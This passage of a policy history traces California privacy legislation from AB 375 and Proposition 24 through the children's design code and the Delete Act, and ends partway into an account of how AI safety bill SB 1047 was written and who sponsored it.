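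Opposition to AB 375 had little effect because the opponents preferred the bill to the ballot initiative. A coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce wrote to legislators, "Although AB 375 is deeply flawed, the 'privacy initiative' is even worse." The coalition wanted the bill to pass, but it also wanted its objections on record so that it could ask for changes later.

### What the initiative offered and what the act gave

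The two texts share a basic design. Each lets Californians find out what a business knows about them and tell it to stop selling that information. They differ in most of the details:

| | Initiative 17-0039 | AB 375 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Revenue of at least $50 million, or sells data on 100,000 people or devices a year, or earns half its revenue from selling data | Revenue above $25 million, or handles data on 50,000 people, households or devices a year, or earns half its revenue from selling data |
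| What a consumer can learn | Categories of data collected, and who received it | The data itself, its sources and the purpose of collecting it, but only the categories of companies that received it |
| Deletion | No right | Right to have a business delete data it collected from the consumer, with nine exceptions |
| What a consumer can stop | Sale, and free sharing for another company's commercial purposes | Sale for money or something else of value |
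| Children | Child's data treated as part of the parent's | No sale of data on anyone known to be under 16 without consent, which a parent must give for children under 13 |
| Charging more for privacy | Banned | Allowed if the difference reflects the value of the data |
| Private lawsuits | For data breaches and other violations, without proof of injury | For certain data breaches only |
| Other enforcement | Public agencies and whistleblowers | Attorney general only, after 30 days for the business to fix the violation |
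| Later changes | Voters must approve, except as the measure itself allows | Any ordinary bill |

The companies gained most from AB 375's limits on private lawsuits. Under the initiative, customers could have sued a business that kept selling their data after they told it to stop, and millions of them could have joined a single class action. AB 375 leaves such cases to the attorney general, who can seek up to $7,500 for each intentional violation. The state has a limited number of lawyers to bring these cases, and a business gets 30 days to fix a violation before they can sue.

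Consumers can still sue if a business fails to keep reasonable security and someone steals certain sensitive, unencrypted data, such as Social Security numbers or medical information. A court can award between $100 and $750 per consumer for each incident, or the actual loss if that is higher. A breach affecting a million Californians could cost a company between $100 million and $750 million. The provision came from another of Dodd's bills, SB 1121, which the state's association of consumer attorneys had co-sponsored. The association also supported AB 375, though it called that bill much narrower than its own.

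Even for breaches, the act limited consumers' ability to sue. A consumer seeking those fixed sums first had to give the business 30 days' notice, and could not pursue them if the business corrected the problem in that time. The attorney general could then take over the case or forbid the consumer to proceed. Judiciary Committee staff found no relevant precedent for letting an official block a private suit without giving a reason. A late amendment also stopped people from basing a claim under another statute on the act, which staff thought would rule out suits under California's Unfair Competition Law.

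The other large concession was a narrower definition of a sale. The initiative's definition included giving data to a partner for free if the partner used it commercially. AB 375 counts a transfer as a sale only if the company gets something of value in return. Staff wrote that it was "unclear why this change was made". The practical effect of the change would depend on how courts read the phrase "other valuable consideration", because online advertising companies often exchange data without paying each other.

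The act went further than the initiative on several other points. It added a right to deletion and let people see their actual data and take it to another company. The law firm Hunton (2018) noted that the June 21 version already expanded some of the initiative's disclosure requirements. The act's lower thresholds also brought in many medium-sized businesses that the initiative would not have covered. The description "lighter version" therefore fits AB 375's much weaker enforcement but not the rights it gave people.

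The rules for later amendment may have mattered as much to the companies as anything in the table. The Chamber's coalition warned that if voters passed the initiative, the Legislature would be "virtually unable to amend the law in the future". AB 375 is not protected from amendment in this way. Assembly staff expected a second bill to correct its errors before it took effect on January 1, 2020, and opponents had already begun to send in their lists. The act also overrides city and county rules on the collection and sale of personal data, so advocates could no longer use local rules as Jackie Speier had against the banks.

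### Who thought the deal too weak

Media Alliance, a Bay Area advocacy group, was the only privacy advocate among the 31 listed opponents. It said it was "somewhat desperate" for the Legislature to act on online privacy but objected to a last-minute deal meant to keep a stronger measure off the ballot. It also criticized the bill's narrower definition of a sale, its limits on private suits, and its permission to charge more for privacy, which the group called "codifying price discrimination".

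Other groups supported the bill only if it was amended. Consumers Union, an early supporter of the initiative, sent legislators a letter on the day of the vote, *AB 375, California Consumer Privacy Act* (2018), that applauded many provisions but asked for changes. It was too late to amend the bill, as Consumers Union must have known, so the letter was in effect a first request for the following session. CALPIRG, another consumer group, took the same position because of concerns about enforcement and pricing. EFF and the ACLU, which had both backed the broadband version in 2017, appear on neither list in the Assembly's analysis and had not joined the initiative's coalition.

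Judiciary Committee staff also worried about pricing, warning that AB 375 could help turn privacy, which California's constitution names as an inalienable right, into "a luxury product" for those who could afford it. Supporters replied that companies could already refuse service to anyone who would not share data. The bill at least barred such refusals and required any financial incentive to be reasonable and tied to the value of the data.

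Consumer Watchdog supported the compromise, although in 2003 it had urged Larsen to reject one and go to the voters. Simpson conceded that AB 375 might not be as strong as the initiative, but said the initiative had "provided the leverage to reach a compromise" with meaningful protections. He was probably right that the groups could not have won as much by lobbying alone, given what had happened to the broadband bill nine months earlier. His argument does not settle whether they could have won more in November.

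Mactaggart defended the act mainly by appealing to its purpose. In *Testimony of Alastair Mactaggart*, Mactaggart (2018) told a US Senate committee that October that he and his colleagues had started from transparency, because people cannot control their data until they know what companies are collecting. By that standard, giving up the initiative for AB 375 was a good trade, since the act lets people see the data itself and the initiative promised only categories. This defense is a weaker answer to Media Alliance, because a customer who learns that a company has ignored her instructions still cannot sue.

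### The bargain in invented numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows why both sides might prefer a statute to an election, and how much each should be willing to give up to get one. Suppose an initiative has a 60% chance of passing and would cost the industry 100 if it did, and that fighting it would cost 20. Going to the ballot then costs the industry 80 on average, 60 from the initiative and 20 from the campaign, so it should accept any statute that would cost it less.

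Suppose also that the proponents value the measure at 100 and would have to spend 10 on the autumn campaign. Going to the ballot is then worth 60 minus 10, or 50, to them, and they should accept any statute worth more than 50. If a statute costs the industry as much as it is worth to the proponents, both sides will prefer any statute worth between 50 and 80 to an election.

Written generally, with *p* for the chance of passing, the industry's maximum is *p* times the cost of the measure, plus the cost of fighting it. The proponents' minimum is *p* times the value of the measure, minus the cost of campaigning for it. A change in the polls moves both:

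| Chance of passing | Least the proponents should accept | Most the industry should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 50 |
| 45% | 35 | 65 |
| 60% | 50 | 80 |
| 75% | 65 | 95 |

If a statute is worth 55, the industry should refuse it when the initiative has a 30% chance of passing. At 60% both sides should accept it, and at 75% the proponents should hold out for more. A scandal like Cambridge Analytica that raises the measure's chances by 15 points is therefore worth 15 to the proponents in negotiations, though they did nothing to cause it. The formula stops applying above 80%, because the industry would concede more than 100 under it when it could simply drop its campaign and accept the measure.

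The range is 30 wide in every row, the sum of the two campaign budgets, because the only gain the two sides can share in this version of the model is the money they save by not campaigning.

Signatures matter for the same reason as polls. Until a petition has enough of them, it may fail. If the measure has only an even chance of reaching the ballot, the industry's expected cost falls from 80 to 40, and a statute it would gladly accept in June looks too expensive in January. This may be why there is so little evidence of serious bargaining over AB 375 before the campaign had its signatures. The calculation depended on whether the companies believed Mactaggart would also pay for the autumn campaign, not on the $3 million he had already spent, which he could not get back either way.

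The model assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If the proponents instead put their chance of winning at 80% and the industry puts it at 40%, the proponents will want at least 70 and the industry will offer at most 60. The two sides will then go to the ballot, even though a deal would have saved both of them money. With these numbers, talks fail whenever the proponents' estimate is more than 30 points above the industry's. Public polling can make a deal more likely by narrowing that gap, even when the results favor one side.

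A more serious simplification is the assumption that a provision costs one side exactly what it is worth to the other, which is rarely true. Suppose the right to sue accounts for 40 of the initiative's cost to the industry but only 25 of its worth to the proponents, and that a right to deletion would cost the industry 10 and be worth 15 to the proponents. A statute that drops the lawsuits and adds deletion then costs the industry 70, less than its earlier 80, and is worth 90 to the proponents, far more than their earlier 50. AB 375 made roughly this trade, which helps to explain how the proponents could gain more rights on paper while the companies escaped most of the liability. Media Alliance presumably valued the lawsuits much more highly than Mactaggart did, but only the proponents can withdraw a measure, so the deal depended on their valuation.

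Businesses also had different interests in the bargain. The initiative would not have covered a grocery chain with $30 million in revenue that did not sell data, but AB 375 did. Google and Comcast received concessions in exchange for broader coverage that brought in businesses like that. This may be one reason so many retailers, restaurants and grocers opposed the bill, when hardly any of them appear among the main donors against the initiative.

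The model also assumes that a statute is permanent. If a statute is worth 60 to the proponents, but there is a 30% chance that the Legislature will later weaken it until it is worth 20, its expected value is 48. That is less than the 50 they could expect from an election, so they should turn the deal down. The same risk reduces what the companies expect to lose from the statute. Proponents who take the deal anyway need a way to discourage later cuts, most obviously a believable threat to go back to the ballot.

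IAPP reported that everyone involved had known amendments were coming. Legislators turned SB 1121, Dodd's data breach bill, into the first amendments to the new act, and it became law on September 23, 2018, less than three months after AB 375, according to LegiScan's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2018). Industry groups pressed for more amendments in 2019. Mactaggart wrote in an open letter, quoted in AdExchanger's *The Privacy Advocate That Brought You The CCPA Has A New, Tougher*, that they had "explicitly prioritized weakening the CCPA", and he filed the initiative that became Proposition 24 that same year.

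## 2019 to 2023: Proposition 24, the children's design code and the Delete Act

In 2019, before the Consumer Privacy Act took effect, both industry and privacy groups brought bills to change it. Nobody was collecting signatures for a ballot measure that session. The amendments that passed were small, and the two bills that would have strengthened the act most both failed. Mactaggart went back to the ballot in 2020 with Proposition 24. Two later privacy laws, on children's use of online services and on data brokers, began as sponsored bills and passed without a ballot measure to support them.

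### Industry's bills

Legislators proposed more than a dozen bills to amend the Consumer Privacy Act in 2019, and fewer than half passed both houses, according to AdExchanger. AB 1416, by Assemblymember Ken Cooley, would have let businesses sell the data of people who had opted out of sales, for purposes such as preventing fraud. Courthouse News' *Efforts to Gut Consumer Privacy Act Largely Fail* reported that Cooley withdrew the bill just before a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing that July.

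AB 873, by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, reached a vote. It would have widened the act's exemption for "deidentified" data, which a business cannot reasonably link to a particular person. A lawyer for Common Sense Media, the children's charity whose lobbying arm had sponsored AB 375, warned that the wider exemption could include internet addresses and browser fingerprints, which companies can use to track people. The committee's chair, Hannah-Beth Jackson, offered amendments, but Irwin refused them. Jackson said the act was already "a pretty weak cup of tea" and that AB 873 would turn it into water. The bill failed when the committee split 3–3.

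Irwin told the committee that Mactaggart's group was neutral on AB 873. It is odd that the group stayed out of one of the year's main fights over the act, since Mactaggart later cited industry's 2019 lobbying as a reason for returning to the ballot.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed five amendments to the Consumer Privacy Act and two related bills on October 11, according to Ropes & Gray's *California Governor Signs CCPA Amendments and Other Data Privacy Related Bills* (2019). AB 25 exempted employees' and job applicants' data from most of the act for a year. The bill's opponents became neutral after its author, Ed Chau, agreed to make employers tell workers what data they collected and why. AB 1564 let businesses that operate only online take requests by email instead of by telephone. Most of the bills that passed were largely uncontested, according to AdExchanger's *California Gov Newsom Signs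 7 CCPA Bills Into Law*. AB 1202, one of the related bills, attracted little attention but became important later. It required data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct dealings with, to register with the attorney general.

### Why the stronger bills failed

The ACLU of California, EFF and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse sponsored AB 1760, whose author was Buffy Wicks, a Democrat from Oakland. The bill would have required businesses to get a person's consent before sharing their personal data with another company, even for free, and to collect only the data they needed to provide a service the person had asked for. It would also have ended discounts in exchange for data, removed the 30 days a business had to fix a violation, and let local prosecutors enforce the act.

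There were 26 listed supporters and 27 listed opponents. Apart from the sponsors, the supporters were companies such as DuckDuckGo, Brave and Proton, which sell privacy as a feature of their products. The opponents included the Chamber of Commerce, the state's bankers, grocers and retailers, and the main associations of online advertisers.

In *AB 1760* (2019), staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued mainly from the 2018 bargain. They listed what each side had gained and given up, and warned that Wicks's bill would alter, if not eliminate, the main terms. "The ink on the CCPA has not yet dried," they wrote. Chau, the author of the 2018 act, still chaired the committee. EFF and the ACLU had not been parties to the deal, so the committee was in effect holding them to terms that Mactaggart had accepted.

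The staff also objected, independently of the deal, that AB 1760 would delay the whole act until January 2021 and so give Congress another year to override it.

Wicks withdrew the bill the day before its April hearing, intending to revive it the following year. EFF's Tsukayama (2019) told the bill's supporters in *Update on A.B. 1760* that Wicks was the only committee member who had come out in favor of it. A lawyer quoted by ACLU of Southern California complained that big tech had "privatized the Privacy Committee." Wicks tried again in 2020 with AB 3119, which was built around the same limit on collection, but it did not become law either.

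SB 561 was a much shorter bill with a more powerful sponsor, Attorney General Xavier Becerra. Jackson was its author. It left people's rights under the act alone and changed how the state and consumers could enforce them:

- Consumers could sue over any violation, and not only over data breaches.
- The attorney general would no longer have to give a business 30 days to fix a violation before suing.
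- The attorney general could publish general guidance, but businesses could no longer ask the office for individual legal advice.

Becerra's best argument was that giving companies 30 days to fix a violation would always make it cheaper to wait. A company might reasonably expect his office never to notice a particular violation, and if the office did notice, the company could fix the problem then and pay no penalty. Companies that had spent money on complying from the start would be at a disadvantage.

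Opponents replied that the wider right to sue broke the 2018 deal. Jackson's staff answered in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 561* (2019) that one Legislature cannot bind the next, and that the original initiative had gone much further than SB 561, with damages of $1,000 to $3,000 for each violation. They also cited an ACLU poll in which 94% of Californians wanted the right to take companies to court. That figure calls for caution, because the ACLU was campaigning on the subject and respondents did not have to weigh any drawbacks.

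The Senate Judiciary Committee approved SB 561 by 6 votes to 2, although several senators said they would need to see changes before supporting it further, according to Perkins Coie's *Takeaways from CA Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2019). The Appropriations Committee then held the bill in its suspense file on May 16, as LegiScan's *CA SB561* shows, and gave no public reason.

Unlike most bills from government sponsors, SB 561 met heavy resistance. Its nearly 60 listed opponents included hospitals, carmakers, cemeteries and the state's news publishers. In 2015 the publishers had cosponsored SB 178, which restricted police access to data.

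In June 2018 the companies had accepted a limited right to sue because the alternative was an initiative with a much broader one. A year later, if SB 561 failed, the existing act would stay in place, which suited them better. That is probably the main reason SB 561 failed. Some legislators may also have felt bound by the deal they had voted for, and others may have wanted to see the act in operation first. The same attitudes helped protect the act from industry, since Jackson and others on her committee also resisted AB 873.

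### Back to the ballot

Mactaggart announced a new initiative in September 2019, days after the session ended. In the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed 2020 ballot measure would tighten California data privacy law* (2019), he called the 2018 act "a great baseline" but said Californians deserved additional rights. The measure's findings, in Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Text of the California Privacy Rights Act*, give a second reason, that some of the 2019 bills would have weakened the act significantly and future ones might succeed. By then most of those bills had failed or had lost their most contentious provisions. His fear was still reasonable, because industry could try again every year and one success would be enough to weaken the act.

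This second aim is also why he took the measure to the voters instead of trading it for another bill that a later Legislature could weaken.

EFF and ten other groups wrote to Mactaggart asking him to strengthen the first draft, EFF reported at the time. The measure's opponents later said he had rejected almost all their suggestions. On one important point, the version on the ballot was weaker than the first draft. The September draft, as AdExchanger described it, would have required businesses to get consent before selling sensitive data, such as health information or a person's precise location. The final text let them use and sell it unless the person objected. The start date for most of the measure also moved from 2021 to 2023.

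In the official ballot arguments, opponents said technology companies had helped write the measure "behind closed doors". The softer rule on sensitive data fits that account, but Mactaggart may have wanted to reduce the risk of an expensive campaign against him. If the measure had been a bill, the groups could have taken their objections to a legislative committee, but because it was an initiative, they could only ask Mactaggart to change it and then oppose it if he refused.

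Proposition 24 gave people new rights to correct their data and to limit the use of sensitive data. It also did some of what AB 1760 and SB 561 would have done:

| What advocates or Becerra wanted in 2019 | What Proposition 24 did |
|---|---|
| Rules for sharing data as well as selling it | Yes, but only for sharing used to target ads based on activity across different companies' sites and apps |
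| Consent before a business shares data | No, consumers must still object, except for children under 16 |
| Collection only of what a requested service needs | Partly, with a test based on the business's own disclosed purposes |
| No 30 days to fix a violation before the state acts | Yes |
| A right to sue over any violation | No, but consumers can also sue over breaches of email addresses and passwords |
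| An end to discounts in exchange for data | No |
| Enforcement by local prosecutors | No, but a new state agency enforces the act alongside the attorney general |

The change on sharing addressed an argument by Facebook and similar companies that they did not "sell" data when they let others use it to target advertising. EPIC, a privacy research group in Washington, judged in its review *California's Proposition 24* that the measure closed this loophole. Mactaggart also made a concession to smaller businesses. A company now fell under the act if it handled data on 100,000 consumers or households, up from 50,000, and devices no longer counted toward the total.

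### What legislators could still change

Under Proposition 24, legislators can amend the law by a simple majority in each house, but only if the amendment is consistent with the measure's purposes and furthers them. Opponents can ask a court to strike down an amendment that weakens privacy. The restriction also covers the parts of the 2018 act that the initiative reproduced unchanged. Mactaggart therefore got for the act in 2020 most of the protection from amendment that he had given up in June 2018.

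If voters approved the measure, another clause would void any conflicting law enacted after January 1, 2020, including laws passed before the election. Without this clause, companies might have tried to weaken the act before the restriction took effect.

Goldman, a law professor and critic of the measure, argued in *Californians* that this took away most of the Legislature's power over consumer privacy. Supporters answered that legislators could still strengthen the law. The text offers support to both sides, since one of its stated purposes is to strengthen privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation." A company could cite those words to challenge a strict new rule. Legislators continued to pass privacy laws, and in 2022 they declared in the children's design code that it furthered the purposes of Proposition 24.

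### A split among privacy groups

The people and groups that had worked together on privacy in 2018 and 2019 disagreed about the measure:

| For | Neither for nor against | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, the California NAACP, Senator Robert Hertzberg | EFF | The ACLU of California, the Consumer Federation of California, Color of Change, the League of Women Voters, Public Citizen, Mary Stone Ross |

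Ross had been president of Mactaggart's 2018 campaign. The California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 24* also includes the official argument against the measure. One person who signed that opposing argument led a group called Californians for Privacy Now, the name Chris Larsen's coalition had used in 2003.

EFF and Consumer Reports disagreed partly about what Proposition 24 meant. The 2018 act already let a business offer discounts to customers who gave up their data, a practice both groups wanted to end. Proposition 24 added that loyalty clubs did not break the act's rule against treating people differently for using their rights. EFF thought this would let a supermarket withhold a discount from anyone who refused to let it collect and pass on a detailed record of their shopping. Consumer Reports concluded that the provision did not meaningfully change existing law.

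A similar disagreement concerned browser signals, which let a person tell every website at once not to sell their data. EFF read the measure as letting each business choose between obeying the signal and posting an opt-out link. Regulations adopted after the vote required businesses to obey the signal whether or not they posted a link, so on this point the critics' fear did not come true.

Their other main objection was about enforcement. EFF wrote that without a right to sue, people depend on an agency that will never have enough staff to pursue every violation and that companies will try to influence. It pointed out that Mactaggart had included such a right in his 2018 initiative. He could have put it back in 2020, when he did not need the Legislature's agreement, but he chose not to, which fits the low value he had apparently put on lawsuits in 2018.

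Opponents also objected that Proposition 24 extended an exemption for employers. Workers would have gained full rights over their data when the exemption in AB 25 expired in January 2021, but the proposition delayed those rights until 2023.

Voters approved Proposition 24 by 9,384,625 votes to 7,305,431, or 56.23%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 24, Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. By 2023 Mactaggart had spent more than $9 million on his initiatives, according to Bloomberg Law's *'I'm Not in Tech's Pocket'* (2023).

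### The ride-hailing companies' measure

Uber, Lyft and DoorDash used the same ballot to escape a law rather than strengthen one. In 2019 legislators were considering AB 5, a bill that would make many of the companies' drivers employees with a right to the minimum wage and overtime. That August the three companies pledged $90 million for a ballot measure in case they could not reach a deal. The threat was credible, but legislators passed AB 5 anyway. The companies had no signatures yet, and the unions firmly supported the bill.

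They carried it out with Proposition 22, which let them treat drivers as independent contractors with some guaranteed pay and benefits. Together with Instacart and Postmates, they spent about $200 million, then a record for a California ballot measure, and won about 59% of the vote. The measure requires seven-eighths of each house to approve any amendment, so in practice legislators cannot change it. Unions and drivers sued, but the California Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

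Mactaggart's campaigns had shown that a single wealthy person could use a ballot initiative to force the Legislature to regulate large companies. An advocacy group that relies on initiatives has to expect that those companies may sponsor their own, and they can afford to spend many times as much on them.

### The privacy agency

Proposition 24 also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which has a five-member board. The agency writes the detailed regulations, investigates businesses and can fine them. The attorney general can still sue businesses and can tell the agency to pause its own proceedings during the lawsuit.

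The measure gave the agency $5 million for its first year and $10 million a year after that, adjusted for the cost of living. The California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2020) put this at less than 1% of the state's general fund budget. The sum is small for supervising every large business in California, but legislators do not have to approve it again each year. A bill to create such an agency would have had to pass the appropriations committees, one of which had just held SB 561.

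The agency's first major regulations were due to take effect on March 29, 2023. The next day the Chamber of Commerce sued, arguing that the state had to wait a year after finishing the regulations before enforcing them, according to the law firm Metaverse Law. A trial court agreed. An appeals court reversed the ruling in early 2024, shortly before the year was over, so the Chamber still got most of the delay it wanted.

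The restriction on amendments binds the Legislature but not the agency, which can write its regulations strictly or loosely. EPIC complained in *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better* that the agency had gutted its rules on risk assessments, the reports in which companies weigh the dangers of what they do with data against the benefits. Companies that can no longer get the Legislature to weaken the statute can still lobby the people who interpret it, including Mactaggart, who now sits on the agency's board.

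Enforcement has nevertheless expanded. The agency was preparing to audit businesses' compliance in 2026, according to Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass' *2026 Spring Privacy Report* (2026). The agency has also begun sponsoring bills itself.

### A British code for California

The Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, AB 2273, came from the 5Rights Foundation, a British charity founded to campaign for children's rights online. Its founder, Beeban Kidron, is a film director who sits in the House of Lords as Baroness Kidron. She had won an amendment to Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 that required the privacy regulator to write a code for online services that children are likely to use. The code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply.

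5Rights then sponsored a bill based on the code in California. Wicks was again the author, this time with a Republican, Jordan Cunningham, and Common Sense Media backed the bill too. AB 2273 applied to businesses covered by the Consumer Privacy Act if people under 18 were likely to use their online services. Such a business would have to:

1. Assess the risks of each service to children, in writing, before offering it to the public, and make a plan to reduce them.
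2. Estimate users' ages with reasonable certainty, or else give every user the protections meant for children.
3. Set children's privacy settings to a high level by default.
4. Avoid using children's data in ways it knows will harm them, and avoid designs that manipulate them into giving up more data.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $2,500 for each child affected, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional. A business that had largely complied would get 90 days to fix a problem first.

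Technology and business associations opposed the bill, but nobody in either house voted against it on the floor. The Senate passed it 33–0 in August 2022, and Newsom signed it on September 15.

Three years earlier, Wicks had been unable to persuade anyone else on the privacy committee to support AB 1760. The sponsors of AB 2273 had no more ballot leverage than the sponsors of that bill. The subject probably made the most difference, because few legislators want to explain a vote against protecting children. It also helped that YouTube, TikTok and Instagram had all changed their settings for teenagers around the time the British code came into force, which made it hard for their lobbyists to claim that such rules were unworkable.

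AB 2273 also did not give anyone a new right to sue. Another bill by Cunningham and Wicks that year, AB 2408, would have made social media companies liable for designs that addict children. It died in the Senate Appropriations Committee, so a focus on children was not enough by itself to get a bill passed. As in 2018 and 2019, companies seem to have fought hardest against liability.

### The code in court

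NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued in December 2022, before any company had to comply. Its main argument was that the act violated the First Amendment. The case has produced several rulings:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Federal district court | Blocked the whole act while the case continued |
| August 2024 | Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals | Kept the block on the risk assessments, but lifted it from most of the act and sent the case back |
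| March 2025 | Federal district court | Blocked the whole act again |

The state appealed the March 2025 ruling.

The risk assessments were the easiest part of the act to challenge. They required a company to consider whether its service could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The appeals court held that this probably made companies into censors for the state, because they would have to decide which lawful speech was bad for children and act on that judgment. The state argued that it was regulating how companies use data and design their products, but it could not easily separate the design of a service from the material on it.

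The appeals court faulted how the lower court had analyzed the rest of the act. The US Supreme Court had ruled that summer, in another of NetChoice's cases, that anyone asking a court to strike down a whole law must show how it works across all its applications. The district judge did that analysis and again found that NetChoice was likely to win. She reasoned that one cannot tell whether children are likely to use a service without looking at what it contains, so the act's coverage depended on the content of speech.

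Borrowing the text had political advantages, but Kidron's code came from Britain, which has no First Amendment. British regulators can tell a company to consider whether its content harms children, but an American court will treat much the same instruction as a restriction on speech. Legislators had little reason to spend time on this problem, because a unanimous vote for children's safety would not hurt them even if a court later blocked the act.

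A ballot measure would probably have fared no better, because the First Amendment applies to laws passed by voters as well as those passed by legislators. The threat of a ballot measure can get a bill signed, but the resulting law can still be challenged as unconstitutional.

### The Delete Act

The 2018 act's right to deletion hardly applied to data brokers, because they mostly collect data from apps, shops and public records rather than from the person concerned. AB 1760 would have extended the right to any data about a person. Committee staff objected that people could then erase information a business had taken from a public record, which the First Amendment may protect.

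Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which had co-sponsored AB 1760, sponsored a narrower bill in 2023. SB 362, by Democratic Senator Josh Becker, applied only to data brokers and kept the existing exception for public records. People could already tell brokers to stop selling their data, but they had to send a separate request to each of about 500 registered brokers. The bill required the privacy agency to build a website where one request would reach all of them.

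Data brokers and advertisers fought the bill. Their associations argued that companies use brokers' data to catch fraud and confirm identities, and that small businesses need it to find customers. They also warned that firms would begin filing deletion requests in bulk for a fee. Some of these concerns were serious, and the act exempts data that federal credit-reporting and financial privacy laws already cover. But the brokers had few allies among the public, since most people have never heard of the companies that sell their information. Pluralistic's *California's privacy obstacle course* (2026) blames the trade for harms including phishing, discrimination in hiring and the rounding up of migrants.

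Newsom signed the bill in October 2023. The system, called the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, opened to the public on January 1, 2026, and works as follows:

1. A person confirms that they live in California and enters details such as their name, date of birth, email addresses and phone numbers.
2. The agency converts these details into scrambled codes, so that brokers do not receive the details themselves.
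3. Each broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matches. Brokers had to begin doing so on August 1, 2026, and must check for new requests at least every 45 days.
4. If there is a match, the broker deletes the data it holds on that person, including any guesses it has made about them.
5. The broker must keep deleting new data about the person as it arrives, unless they cancel the request.

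The last step is important because brokers constantly buy new data, and a single deletion would have had little effect after a few months.

A broker can owe $200 a day for each request it ignores, so ignoring 100,000 requests for ten days could result in a $200 million penalty. The agency does not need to prove harm. Brokers have to log in to the system to download the requests, so the agency can find those that never check it. From 2028, brokers must also pay for an independent audit every three years.

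The system does not cover data that Google, a bank or a supermarket collects from its own customers. A broker can also miss someone if it holds only an old address or a device number that the person did not enter. The most important limit is that people still have to ask for their data to be deleted. EFF had argued in 2020 that most people never change a default setting, and the Delete Act makes the request much easier without changing the default.

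The sponsors of SB 362 had no ballot measure of their own, but they relied on an agency that voters had created in 2020 through Proposition 24. That agency had its own budget to run the deletion system, and AB 1202 had already set up the registry of data brokers. By early 2025 the agency was fining brokers that had failed to register. The design code had passed unanimously, but its sponsors had no such agency behind them, and by then the courts had stopped the attorney general from enforcing it.

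## 2023 to 2024: The Center for AI Safety and SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required companies that train the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for an AI safety research charity. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The sponsors had no ballot measure to threaten him with, and their opponents included some of the world's largest companies and one of the most senior Democrats in Congress.

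### Who wrote the bill

The idea for the bill came from its author, Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, rather than its sponsors. Wiener had attended "A.I. salons" in the city, where young researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology's future, according to a New York Times report quoted in *SB 1047*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that draws on anonymous supporters of the bill. He was discussing AI safety by March 2023, according to *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary*, a filmmaker's notes on the campaign.

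In September 2023, a month before Newsom signed the Delete Act, Wiener published SB 294. This was an intent bill, which declares what the Legislature means to do and cannot go through the normal process until its author adds full text. Legislators use such bills to invite comment. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* shows that the outline already had most of the parts of SB 1047:

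- safety tests for the most advanced models, with the computing power used in training deciding which models counted
- disclosure of each company's safety plans to the state
- liability for foreseeable harm
- identity checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train such a model
- CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies

The release names one outside group that Wiener's staff consulted, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. It describes the others only as experts in industry and academia.

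Wiener then approached the Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which became the bill's sponsors, to help turn the outline into detailed legislation. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described the process on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He said the groups put "additional technical meat on the bones". He added that some bill authors defer heavily to the people they work with, but that Wiener wanted to understand and agree with every part. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024.

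The Action Fund, which Wiener had in effect recruited as a sponsor, was created partly to help legislators like him. Calvin explained on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, in a passage quoted in Pirate Wires' *California's Controversial AI Bill*, that policymakers including Wiener had been contacting the Center for AI Safety. The Center wanted a separate body that could do more direct policy work than a charity can.

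Nobody disputes that the Action Fund helped write the bill, but it is not possible to say who wrote which clause. The Legislative Counsel's contribution is visible only in the digest, the official summary printed at the top of the bill. Calvin's account is the most complete, but he had some reason to stress Wiener's part, since opponents were portraying the bill as the product of a small movement.

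Encode Justice, one of the other two sponsors, was a youth group founded by teenagers, and its main strength was campaigning. The Astral Codex Ten post quotes Dean Ball, a policy researcher and critic of the bill, as saying that the group recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support it. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, also lobbied legislators and worked on amendments with Thomas Woodside of the Action Fund, as the two described on Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Precision-Guided Podcast*.

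Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, was interested in who would control AI and profit from it. The Astral Codex Ten post credits the group with the idea for CalCompute, but if Calvin has the order right, SB 294 included the cluster before Wiener approached any of the three groups. Wiener's office traced the idea to a Stanford proposal. The group's influence is easier to see in a rule requiring large AI developers and cloud companies to publish their prices and charge customers the same rates. The group argued to the Senate Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models, which put startups at a disadvantage.

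### The conflict-of-interest charge

Critics alleged that one sponsor stood to make money from the bill. In *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, Gorrell (2024) pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, an executive at the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling tools for AI safety compliance. Gray Swan launched in June 2024, while the bill was in the Assembly. The bill would have required the developers it covered to have safety tests and outside audits, and Gorrell thought Gray Swan seemed well placed to supply the data for them.

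The overlap was real, and a legislator would have wanted to know about it, but it is much harder to believe that money was the motive. Hendrycks had organized a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI in 2023, and he gave up his shares in Gray Swan after the criticism. He also says he turned down $20 million in shares of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he advised.

### What a developer would have had to do

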